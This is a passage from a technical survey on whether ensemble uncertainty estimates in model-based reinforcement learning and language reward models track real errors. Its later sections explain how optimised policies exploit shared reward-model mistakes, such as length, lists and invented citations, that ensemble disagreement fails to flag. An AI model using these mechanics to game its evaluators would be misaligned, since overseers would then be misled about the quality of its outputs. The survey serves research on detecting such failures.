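where $H$ is the number of expansions of the safe set, $\gamma_n$ measures how much $n$ episodes can reveal about the dynamics, $\beta_n$ is the width of the confidence intervals in standard deviations, and $C$ collects the remaining constants. Doubling the length of an episode raises the right-hand side 64-fold, and $n$ has to grow by at least as much. Such bounds are usually far too high, and ten episodes were enough for the pendulum. But the proof shows only that learning ends, not that anyone could wait for it.

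The walker results suggest that slow expansion is also a problem in practice. The certain set grew noticeably, and the agent learned a walking gait that was not in the initial data. But its return then stopped improving, and the set grew less than on the cart task. Eisele and colleagues conclude that their method does not expand the set efficiently when there are many dimensions, and they suggest adding active exploration. ActSafe's reward for uncertainty could be one way to do this.

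Another option is to change the degree of caution during learning. A fixed $k$ may make the agent too cautious at first, when almost everything is uncertain, or not cautious enough in a part of the environment where one mistake could do serious harm. *DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the aversion to epistemic risk online, in an agent that learns a whole distribution of returns. The agent chooses the level by repeatedly solving a small optimisation problem with a type of Follow-the-Leader algorithm, which picks the setting that would have worked best on everything seen so far. Wu and colleagues report better results than with fixed levels or hand-designed schedules on several classes of tasks. However, a level chosen from past experience may be too low for a hazard that the agent has never met.

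An agent can also hand difficult decisions to a human mentor. Under one possible rule, the agent finds the lowest return that any plausible model predicts for its best plan, and asks for help whenever the mentor would probably do better. For example, if the plausible models predict returns between 2 and 9 and the mentor usually achieves 5, the agent defers. It then watches what happens and discards the models that predicted it badly. If the remaining models predict between 6 and 9, it acts alone. The mentor takes over the risky part of exploration, presumably knowing things the agent doesn't.

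Deferral works only if the agent notices that it needs help. If all its models make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the agent doesn't ask. The mentor also needs time to respond, which a driver about to crash doesn't have. The agent learns mainly about the actions the mentor takes. If the mentor always avoids the staircase, the models will keep disagreeing about it, and the robot will keep asking or stay away.

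## Whether dynamics uncertainty can be trusted outside the training data

Uncertainty penalties, rollout cut-offs and safety filters all rely on a model's uncertainty in situations that its training data don't cover. Eisele and colleagues describe the usual expectation that ensemble members converge to identical predictions within the data and disagree outside it. Tests of this expectation often treat three separate questions as one. A delivery robot that has only driven on dry roads can illustrate them.

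- *Does uncertainty rise off the data?* If so, the ensemble disagrees more about icy roads than about dry ones.
- *Does uncertainty track the size of the error?* If so, the ensemble disagrees most about the roads where its predicted braking distance is furthest from the real one.
- *Does uncertainty track harm?* If so, the ensemble disagrees most where the robot is most likely to hit someone.

Ensemble disagreement can show that a situation is unfamiliar without showing how wrong the predictions are or whether harm is likely. An ensemble that disagrees equally about every icy road flags ice as unfamiliar, but doesn't show which predictions are bad. An ensemble can also correctly agree that the robot will hit a pedestrian, so low disagreement doesn't mean an action is safe. MOPO's guarantee depends on the size of the model's error, whereas a planner that penalises disagreement to prevent collisions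 relies on disagreement being linked to harm.

### Why the data cannot settle predictions far away

Let $f$ be a dynamics model that fits every recorded transition, and let $g$ be any function that is zero at every recorded input and arbitrary elsewhere. Then $f + g$ fits the data exactly as well as $f$ does, so the error of $f$ at an unrecorded input could be any size, whatever uncertainty the model reports there. Preferring one of these functions over another requires assumptions beyond the data. In a Gaussian process, these assumptions are explicit in the kernel. In an ensemble, they are implicit in the architecture, starting weights and training procedure, which engineers rarely select to express a belief about the system being modeled.

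A linear model shows the role of the starting weights. Suppose that each member predicts $w^\top x$, has more weights than there are recorded transitions, and learns by gradient descent until it fits noise-free data exactly. Gradient descent changes the weights only along combinations of the recorded inputs. Write $x_\perp$ for the part of a new input at right angles to all of those inputs. The members then agree about everything except the contribution of $x_\perp$, where each retains its starting weights. If those have a standard deviation of $s$, the disagreement at $x$ is

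$$\operatorname{Var}_i\big(w_i^\top x\big) = s^2\,\lVert x_\perp \rVert^2.$$

Disagreement does increase away from the training data in this case. But doubling $s$ doubles its standard deviation without changing the fit, and the formula doesn't depend on the real dynamics outside the data.

The architecture matters because all the members share it. Suppose the robot's acceleration equals the motor force up to 1.5, after which the wheels slip and acceleration stays at 1.5. The data cover forces from 0 to 1, and every member fits a straight line through zero. Their slopes average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. At a force of 3, the members predict an average acceleration of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.06, but the true acceleration is 1.5, so the error is 25 times the standard deviation. The members disagree three times as much as they did at the edge of the data, but their disagreement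 is still useless for estimating the error.

Collecting more of the same data would not help. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* notes that epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data, but that holds only where more data are collected. A million more trips at low force would make the slopes nearly equal and shrink the disagreement at a force of 3 almost to zero, but the error there would stay at 1.5.

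Researchers therefore have to test whether disagreement is informative in practice, and a result for one robot and architecture may not hold for another.

### Image classifiers under shift

The best-known early tests come from image classification. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. To measure calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. A group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy has a gap of 20 percentage points.

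The study tested *temperature scaling*, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by a single constant tuned on held-out data. It was well calibrated on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose significantly as distortion increased, so good calibration on held-out data didn't carry over to shifted data. Ensembles of ten networks were the best calibrated under larger shifts, and five networks provided most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did not match the ensembles, so the ensembles' advantage didn't come simply from their size.

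The results were less encouraging for inputs that belonged to no known class. When classifiers trained on handwritten digits received images from an unrelated dataset, most methods made confident predictions. For classifiers trained on colour photographs, the ensembles gave high uncertainty on images from an unrelated dataset, so uncertainty did not consistently rise or fail to rise outside the training data.

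This evidence supports ensembles over single networks, but its relevance to reinforcement learning is limited. Researchers chose the distortions in advance, whereas policy optimization favors inputs where the model's errors increase the predicted return.

### Comparing penalties with real prediction errors

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran two tests that come closer to this situation. They trained dynamics ensembles on D4RL datasets for the half-cheetah and the hopper. In the "transfer" test, they compared each model's uncertainty with its squared prediction error on datasets from other policies. In the "exploitation" test, they first trained policies in the model without a penalty. They took the five whose returns the model overestimated most, generated rollouts with them, and replayed every imagined state and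 action in the simulator to find the true next state.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations between uncertainty and error. A value of 1 means ranking predictions by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| Score | Half-cheetah, transfer | Half-cheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
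| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two members' means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

These correlations are substantial for the total standard deviation. Under a normal approximation, a correlation of 0.82 means that the score identifies the worse of two predictions about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 0.61, the figure is about 72%. The drop on the half-cheetah is concerning because the exploitation test contains the kind of states that the penalty is supposed to catch. On the hopper, exploitation made no difference.

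The largest predicted variance did surprisingly well for a score that never compares the members' means. One likely reason is that these simulated robots are deterministic, so any noise a network predicts reflects its own poor fit, and predicted noise is correlated with model error. On a robot with real random disturbances, a network could predict high noise even where its model is accurate. Lu and colleagues note that offline model-based research had so far used only deterministic environments.

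Two further results show that distance from the training data is not the same as prediction error. Lu and colleagues found that errors came in spikes, after which a rollout could return to accurate predictions, rather than building up steadily as the rollout moved away from the data. They then tested how well each score detected the worst 10% of steps, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen bad step scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. For the total standard deviation, that chance was 90% when "worst" meant the largest prediction errors, but 79% when it meant the greatest distance from the training data.

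Lu and colleagues suggest *feature collapse* as an explanation for the lower figure. A network can give two very different inputs almost the same internal features, so an unfamiliar input looks familiar. But low uncertainty far from the training data isn't always a fault. If the model generalises well there, a policy can safely learn from rollouts that leave the data, and Lu and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why model-based methods succeed. It is therefore more important for a penalty to track the size of the model's error than to rise outside the training data.

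Rare, severe errors are harder to identify. When the total standard deviation was used to flag the worst 1% of steps by prediction error, its average precision was 0.25. Averaged over possible thresholds, roughly one flagged step in four was among that worst 1%. This is far better than the 1% expected from random flagging, but a threshold on the standard deviation would also discard many good predictions.

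The correlations probably overstate how well an uncertainty score works once a policy optimises against it. The policies in the exploitation test were trained without a penalty, so training did not push them toward states with low uncertainty. A policy trained with a penalty gains most from states where the predicted reward is too high and the uncertainty is too low. At a rank correlation of 0.61, the score would account for only about 39% of the variation in errors under the same normal approximation, leaving many such states for the policy to exploit.

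Imperfect uncertainty scores can still be useful. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replans with a learned model to make an existing policy more robust, and stops each rollout when two ensemble members differ by more than a threshold. Without this cut-off, the method performed worse than the policy it was supposed to improve. Cutting rollouts by disagreement can therefore prevent model exploitation, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from a good uncertainty score and how much from shorter rollouts.

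### Newer latent models

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, asked the same question about models that learn from images. One test, on a simulated cheetah, used five predictors trained separately on the features of one frozen image encoder. Near the behaviour of a policy trained for the task, the predictors' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the real error in the predicted features. Under random actions the correlation was 0.03 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.08), so disagreement gave essentially no information about which predictions were worse. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either moved away from the policy's usual behaviour.

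In two other model families, disagreement correlated with error at 0.78 and 0.42 across familiar and unfamiliar situations. Disagreement was therefore useful for ranking errors in both, but the correlation varied too much for engineers to assume a value for a new model.

Vakalis tested whether adding a measure of distance from the training data improves the ranking, using a combination fixed in advance that gave equal weight to disagreement and distance. It raised the overall correlation by 0.024 for the five original predictors but lowered the correlation by 0.020 and 0.028 for the other two families. Distance alone was much weaker than disagreement, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.14. These experiments covered one task and one way of combining the scores, but they agree with the finding by Lu and colleagues that distance and error are different things.

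Vakalis also found that whether dynamics uncertainty can be trusted depends on which error one measures. In three models from one family, she compared the imagined and real effects of a short actuator pulse on the cheetah's torso speed five steps later. The predicted change in the features as a whole pointed in a similar direction to the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of that change that determines torso speed was at close to a right angle to the real effect and about twice as large as it should have been. These models predicted the effect on torso speed less accurately than a model that predicted no effect. An uncertainty score could therefore track the overall feature error well and still miss an error in the one quantity that the task depends on. The five predictors from the first test did not show this severe distortion, although they underestimated the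 effect.

### Latent rollouts that return to familiar states

The evidence so far mostly concerns single predictions or a few steps. Dreamer-family agents train on long imagined rollouts, where ensemble disagreement can fail to reveal an earlier prediction error. For example, a model trained mostly on successful behaviour may predict that a stumbling robot soon resumes its normal gait. Every later predicted step then resembles the training data and the ensemble agrees, even though the real robot would have fallen.

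In a one-dimensional example, the state is how far a robot leans from its normal posture. The training data contain only small leans from which the robot recovered, so each ensemble member learns to multiply the lean by some factor at each step. Across members, this factor has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. In reality, a large lean grows by 10% at each step. The rollout follows the ensemble's average prediction.

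| Step | Imagined lean | Real lean | Error so far | Disagreement about the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 0.01 |

The disagreement accurately reflects the members' low uncertainty about how a nearly upright robot moves, but it no longer describes the real robot. Keeping the same member throughout each rollout, as in TS∞, would not help much here. All the members predict a recovery, so their predicted leans would differ by only about 0.13 after five steps.

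Berger and colleagues looked for this behaviour in recurrent state space models. They trained five agents, from different random seeds, on each of four simulated control tasks (a cart-pole, a cheetah, a hopper and a walker). Each agent had five predictors, and the researchers measured the disagreement among them. They tested both the original version of the model, which has Gaussian latent states, and a later version with discrete ones.

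For each agent and task, Berger and colleagues selected ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states and generated ten 50-step rollouts from each. The policy chose its actions from the imagined states, as it does during training. An additional decoder translated the latent states into body positions, which they compared with the positions reached by replaying the same actions in the simulator.

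In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. In rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low, but the error also grew. When the model instead received a new image before every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate and those from unfamiliar states improved. The results were similar for both versions of the model.

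Long imagined rollouts also systematically overestimated reward, while predictions that used new images were accurate. Berger and colleagues found this by comparing predicted rewards with the simulated rewards for the same actions, this time from 1,000 randomly chosen starting states per agent. Their explanation is that the regions with the most training data are also those where a trained agent performs well, so a rollout that drifts towards them collects rewards that the real robot doesn't.

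For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined a low-dimensional ensemble from Infoprop on the half-cheetah. Its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, with large errors and high disagreement. This kind of failure is easier to detect. But the comparison is based on two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, and they call this part of their analysis qualitative.

Berger and colleagues' choice of starting states limits what their study shows about single steps. They defined unfamiliar states as those with the highest disagreement, so disagreement was certain to start high. Some of its later fall could also be regression to the mean, because states selected for an extreme value tend to be followed by less extreme ones. The position error from these states was also high at first, which suggests that high disagreement indicates error. The study can't show how often bad predictions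 have low disagreement, because states with low disagreement would not have counted as unfamiliar. Berger and colleagues rely on earlier work when they describe disagreement as reliable for single steps.

The replayed actions may also exaggerate the errors. The policy chose those actions for the imagined robot, so they no longer suit the real robot once it deviates slightly. A walker may then fall even though it would have stayed upright if the policy had been able to react. On such unstable robots, a small early error grows quickly even if the model is fairly accurate at every step. Disagreement is still a poor measure of the total error because it failed to register that growth, but the reward a policy loses in normal use could be smaller than the measured gap.

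Vakalis provides partial support from a different kind of model. The five image-based predictors predicted futures that varied less than the real ones and moved towards the training data. However, they did not show the full pattern that Vakalis had specified in advance as evidence of attraction towards the training data.

How this affects a method that uses disagreement depends on when the method checks it. A rule that ends a rollout as soon as disagreement is high would stop the rollout in the lean example before it started. A per-step penalty would be large at first but almost zero afterwards, even though the imagined robot goes on to collect reward for walking. Neither would detect the rollouts that began in familiar states and accumulated error while disagreement stayed low. Safety filters that rely on latent disagreement have the same weakness if they learn from long imagined rollouts.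 Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these latent models are built and that better uncertainty estimates alone can't fix it.

### When uncertainty and harm come apart

Even a perfect estimate of prediction error would not necessarily identify danger. A planner compares candidate routes, so an error that is the same for all of them does not affect its choice. If a model overestimates the length of every route by five metres, the shortest route still ranks first. A route can also be dangerous when the prediction error is zero, as when the model correctly predicts a fatal collision.

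Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested whether penalising disagreement reduces collisions. In the simulation, a robot crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It senses distances with lidar but doesn't observe the obstacles' motion directly. At each step, a planner compares 50 action sequences and picks the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{distance to the goal} + \lambda \times \text{risk score}.$$

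The table shows the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision for each of four risk scores. The collision predictor is a small network trained on labels from past episodes. The other two alternatives use measured obstacle positions. One calculates the time until the robot comes too close to an obstacle, and the other calculates the shortest distance to an obstacle along the route.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Shortest distance |
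|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang explains that an obstacle is easy to predict once the robot has seen it, so disagreement can be low right next to it. Penalising disagreement therefore steers the robot towards predictable places, which may include narrow gaps between obstacles.

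The claim that the penalty *increases* collisions is weaker than it looks. If the two sets of 200 episodes are treated as independent, the increase from 26% to 34% gives

$$z = \frac{0.34 - 0.26}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 / 200}} \approx 1.75,$$

which falls short of the conventional threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval for the change runs from a decrease of 1 percentage point to an increase of 17. Wang used the same starting positions and obstacles under every condition, so a paired test could be more sensitive. The net increase of 16 collisions would be significant if no more than 66 episodes had changed their outcome, but Wang doesn't report that number. The advantage of the collision predictor over disagreement, 14% against 34%, is statistically clear.

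The design of the experiment matters more than the significance test. With $\lambda = 0$, the planner's cost has no collision term, so it does not penalize hitting obstacles. Adding disagreement therefore tests whether disagreement can replace a collision cost. MOPO and similar methods add an uncertainty penalty to a reward that can already include a collision cost, and LAMBDA uses uncertainty to make its predicted costs more pessimistic. Wang's result does not show that uncertainty is useless when used in these ways.

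The results also warrant caution because they come from a single-author workshop paper on one simulated navigation task. The ensemble had only three members, so by the earlier formula its variance estimates have a relative standard error of 100%. The baseline's 26% collision rate doesn't match any of the four dynamics models in the paper's main comparison, whose rates with the same planner were 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%. According to the paper, the collision predictor's inputs are the robot's position, heading, velocities and action, but not the positions of the obstacles, which change at random between episodes. It's hard to see how such a network could distinguish states that precede a collision from other states 97% of the time, as Wang reports.

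Training a collision predictor also requires examples of collisions. A simulator can generate them without harm, but in a real warehouse the developers would need either to let the robot cause the accidents that the predictor is meant to prevent or to use someone else's records.

Wang limits the claim to settings where the agent can't observe everything and where costs change abruptly, as they do at the edge of an obstacle. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to work better in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics, which fits the results on D4RL's simulated robots. Wang recommends measuring how well a risk score correlates with real outcomes before using it. This advice is sound even if the paper's main numerical result is uncertain, but following it requires outcome data from situations like those the new policy will encounter.

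### What conformal calibration can repair

Conformal prediction seems to offer a way out, because its guarantee holds for any model, however bad. It takes the errors $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ that a model makes on held-out data and sets a threshold $\hat q$ at the $\lceil (1-\delta)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest of them. With 999 held-out errors and $\delta = 0.1$, this is the 900th smallest. A new error $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ then satisfies

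$$P(\alpha_{\text{new}} \le \hat q) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The proof's only assumption is that the old and new errors are *exchangeable*, meaning all orderings are equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ errors.

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, applies this idea to offline reinforcement learning. UNIQ has no dynamics model. It trains an ensemble of value functions and becomes more pessimistic in states where they disagree. The error on a held-out transition is the amount by which the average value function $\bar V$ contradicts itself from one step to the next:

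$$\alpha_i = \big|\,r_i + \gamma \bar V(s_i') - \bar V(s_i)\,\big|.$$

UNIQ then divides the ensemble's disagreement $\sigma(s)$ by the threshold, which gives $u(s) = \sigma(s)/\hat q$ apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It treats values above 1 as a sign of poor data coverage.

Dividing the disagreement by a typical error can correct a wrong scale. A disagreement of 0.5 may be large on one task and small on another, and the division makes the two more comparable. In an ablation on replay data from the hopper, the full method scored 59.3 and the version without this step scored 16.1. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because both figures come from a single training run and the main results list a score of 101.6 for the full method on the same dataset.

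Rescaling divides every score by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged, so it would not raise any of the rank correlations that Lu and colleagues or Vakalis measured. Upadhyay acknowledges that the step is a "global rescaling" and gives no guarantee for individual states.

The threshold also comes from the errors $\alpha$, but UNIQ applies it to the disagreement $\sigma$, which the guarantee does not cover. Suppose that $\hat q$ is 2, and that disagreement is 0.1 in familiar states and 0.5 in unfamiliar ones. Dividing by $\hat q$ gives 0.05 and 0.25, so UNIQ would treat both kinds of state as well covered.

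A method could calibrate more directly, by finding the factor $c$ for which a dynamics model's real error stays below $c\,\sigma$ on 90% of held-out transitions. But training a new policy changes which transitions occur, so they are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones and coverage can fall. Suppose that 99% of the held-out transitions are familiar, and that the bound holds for 90.7% of these but only 20% of the unfamiliar ones. Overall coverage is then 90%, so the calibration is correct on the held-out data. If half of the new policy's transitions are unfamiliar, coverage drops to about 55%.

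Upadhyay discusses two extensions that address this change. One gives more weight to held-out transitions that resemble those of the new policy. In the example, a calibration set of 1,000 transitions contains ten unfamiliar ones, and each would need about a hundred times the weight of a familiar one. The weighted set would be about as informative as 40 ordinary transitions, and any conclusion about unfamiliar situations would depend on those ten. If the data contained no such transitions, reweighting could not help. The method would also require an estimate of how much more often the new policy visits each kind of situation, which is hard to obtain.

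The other extension adjusts the threshold during use:

$$\hat q_{t+1} = \hat q_t + \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[\alpha_t > \hat q_t] - \delta\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\delta = 0.1$, every error above the threshold raises it by $0.9\eta$, and every other error lowers it by $0.1\eta$. Over a long period, about 90% of errors then fall below the threshold, even if the situations change. But the agent has to observe its real errors, which offline training doesn't allow, and the guarantee covers only the average over time. The misses can all occur in the first minutes on an icy road, when the threshold still reflects dry ones.

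With a fixed dataset, engineers can make the calibration test harder by holding out all the data from one policy rather than random transitions, much as Lu and colleagues did in their transfer test. They can then check whether the uncertainty estimates of a model trained on the remaining data cover its errors on the held-out data. This measures the effect of one real change of policy, but the final policy may differ more from the recorded ones than they differ from each other, especially if it was trained to maximize predicted reward.

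## Whether reward uncertainty can be trusted once the policy has changed

Researchers usually test a reward model on held-out human comparisons from the same source as its training data. A policy trained against the reward model writes different responses, shifted toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

Suppose 1% of the initial policy's responses contain an invented citation, which makes them worse, but the reward model scores these responses 3 and all others 0. About 2% of held-out pairs include such a response, so being confidently wrong about all of them lowers the model's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points and raises its calibration error by at most 0.02. If the policy is then trained with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the share of responses with an invented citation rises to 17% at $\beta = 1$ and to 80% at $\beta = 0.5$, by the $e^{r/\beta}$ rule from earlier. The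 reward model's accuracy and calibration on the held-out pairs stay the same.

### What a convincing test needs

A test of reward uncertainty under optimisation needs three things:

- *Responses from the optimised policy.* Best-of-n sampling can supply them too, because it picks out the responses that the reward model overrates, but it moves less far from the initial policy than reinforcement learning can.
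- *An independent judgement of quality.* A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons may have learned the same mistake. The original annotators may also repeat theirs. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, recall an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences. Its researchers blamed annotators under time pressure, who preferred copied text because they could see quickly that it was accurate.
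- *A check that uncertainty is highest where the reward model overrates.* If uncertainty doubles for every response, a penalty deducts more from all of them but may leave their order unchanged. Among responses with the same high score, the ones with high uncertainty should turn out to be worse.

Researchers who plan to use the uncertainty estimate as a penalty should repeat the test on a policy trained with that penalty, because this training steers the policy toward errors that the estimate misses, as it does with dynamics models.

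### Good calibration with weak uncertainty estimates

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. They copied a pretrained language model, gave each copy a new final layer with random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons. For each copy, they dropped a random half of the comparisons and gave the rest double weight. The models had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

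The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, both on Reddit posts and on news articles that it had not trained on. But good calibration is little evidence that a model's confidence separates its right predictions from its wrong ones. A model that gave a probability of 62% for every pair, and was right 62% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence was the same for the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong.

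Gleave and Irving first tried active learning, which uses uncertainty to decide which comparisons people should label. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and asked for a label on the one that looked most informative, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Picking the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most did no better than picking at random.

This could have meant that all the comparisons were about equally informative, so they also tested the uncertainty directly. They trained one reward model on the full dataset, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels from them. They then trained an ensemble on part of the relabelled data. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its real error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Under the normal approximation used earlier for dynamics models, a correlation of 0.36 means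 that, of two predictions, the one with more disagreement is the worse one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Gleave and Irving suggest that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. That seems optimistic, because a variance estimated from 42 members already has a relative standard error of only about 22%, so adding members would remove little sampling noise. Their other explanation, that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model and stayed close to it, is more convincing.

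The study's correlations describe a fairly easy case. It did not train a policy, and it can't detect mistakes in the human comparisons because the reward model used as ground truth had learned from the same people.

### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about shared pretraining a year later, using the 25 reward models per task and size described earlier. They built *fine-tuning ensembles*, whose five members share one pretrained model, and *pretraining ensembles*, whose five members each start from a separately pretrained one. There were three tasks:

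- summarising Reddit posts;
- writing an assistant's next reply in a dialogue, with human comparisons of helpfulness;
- summarising news articles so that the summary is consistent with the source. Here the reward models learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another, and not from comparisons.

The best-of-n results show the size of the gap between models with the same pretraining seed and models with different ones. When a 220-million-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 1.99. Other models with the same pretraining seed gave those summaries 1.91, while models with a different seed gave them 1.71. A fine-tuning ensemble, whose members share a pretraining seed, would therefore have detected less than a third of the overrating measured with the differently pretrained models, and even that measurement may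 be too low.

Pretraining ensembles also selected better summaries. With reward models of 3 billion parameters, the highest-scoring of 64 summaries beat one from the initial policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model scored them, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with a pretraining ensemble. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons judged which summary was better.

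Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. The next table gives that judge's average score for dialogue-task policies trained against the smallest reward models as the KL penalty is weakened.

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, average | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
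| Fine-tuning ensemble, average minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, average | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, average minus standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Using different pretraining seeds for the ensemble members delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Larger reward models were less prone to it. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and a KL weight of 0.025, even a policy trained on a single reward model scored 2.32, and one trained on the average of a pretraining ensemble scored 2.55.

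The rows with a deduction indirectly test whether disagreement identified the overrated responses. If it did, subtracting it should have helped most with the weakest KL penalty. The deduction helped the fine-tuning ensemble slightly and made the pretraining ensemble worse. Eisenstein and colleagues give no error bars, so these differences could be partly noise, but they are not evidence that disagreement predicted overrating well.

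Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per Reddit post every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less similar as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining seeds. Disagreement within the ensemble therefore increased as the responses became unfamiliar, but the models can still agree about the particular features that the policy is exploiting.

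### Mistakes that every member made

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such features by reading the outputs. In the dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data. They made up about half of the policy's responses after training with any one of three members of a five-member pretraining ensemble, or with the whole ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extrapolated that preference to summaries far longer than those in its training data. The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict its source.

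How serious the problem looked depended on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the reward data, compare the responses of policies trained against their largest reward models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the win rate fell more often under PaLM 2 than under the judge trained on the reward data, which had missed some of the damage.

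### Why agreement is not evidence of correctness

If five witnesses all read the same mistaken newspaper report, their agreement adds nothing to the report. Members of an ensemble that share training data and a base model are in a similar position. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the point precisely. Suppose that each of $J$ reward models scores a response as its true quality plus an error $c + u_j$, where all the models share $c$, and $u_j$ belongs to model $j$ alone. If these parts are independent and average to zero, then

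$$\text{error variance of the average score} = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

Disagreement between the models doesn't reflect the error they share. If five models have a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.25, their average score has an error variance of 1.05, but their expected disagreement is only 0.2. If five other models have no shared error and an individual error variance of 1, their average score has an error variance of only 0.2, but their expected disagreement is 0.8, so choosing the ensemble with less disagreement would mean choosing the less accurate one.

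Adding members does not help much. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$ and equal variances, averaging $J$ of them reduces the error variance only as much as averaging

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent models would. In an audit with models from three families, Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four were worth about 1.5 independent models. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8.

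As Afrin and Shihab explain, the figure of 1.5 may be too low because they measured errors relative to another learned judge. If that judge makes random mistakes with variance $\tau^2$, subtracting its score adds the same mistake to every model's apparent error, which makes it indistinguishable from an error the models share. Using two judges with independent mistakes would solve the problem, because the covariance between the errors measured against one judge and those measured against the other would not contain the judges' mistakes. But two language models trained on similar data are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

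Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no formula can extract the shared error from the scores. Let $h$ be any function of the response that averages to zero. If every response's true quality were higher by $h$ and every model's error lower by $h$, all the scores would be the same. Five models that correctly give a real citation a high score can therefore produce the same data as five that all mistakenly give an invented one a high score. Only outside evidence, such as someone looking up the citation, can distinguish the two cases.

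Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage that selection can do. For normally distributed errors, the best of $K$ responses is overrated on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $v$ is the error variance of the average score and the models have no constant offset. With $K = 32$ and the first example's variance of 1.05, the limit is 2.7. An engineer who saw only the disagreement of 0.2 and assumed independent errors would put the variance at 0.05 and the limit at 0.6.

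Eisenstein and colleagues also give a geometric reason for the failure. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary where a model changes its answer, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation pushes responses away from that boundary, into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same weakness in other estimators that don't account for distance from the data, such as dropout.

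### Four estimators on fixed comparisons

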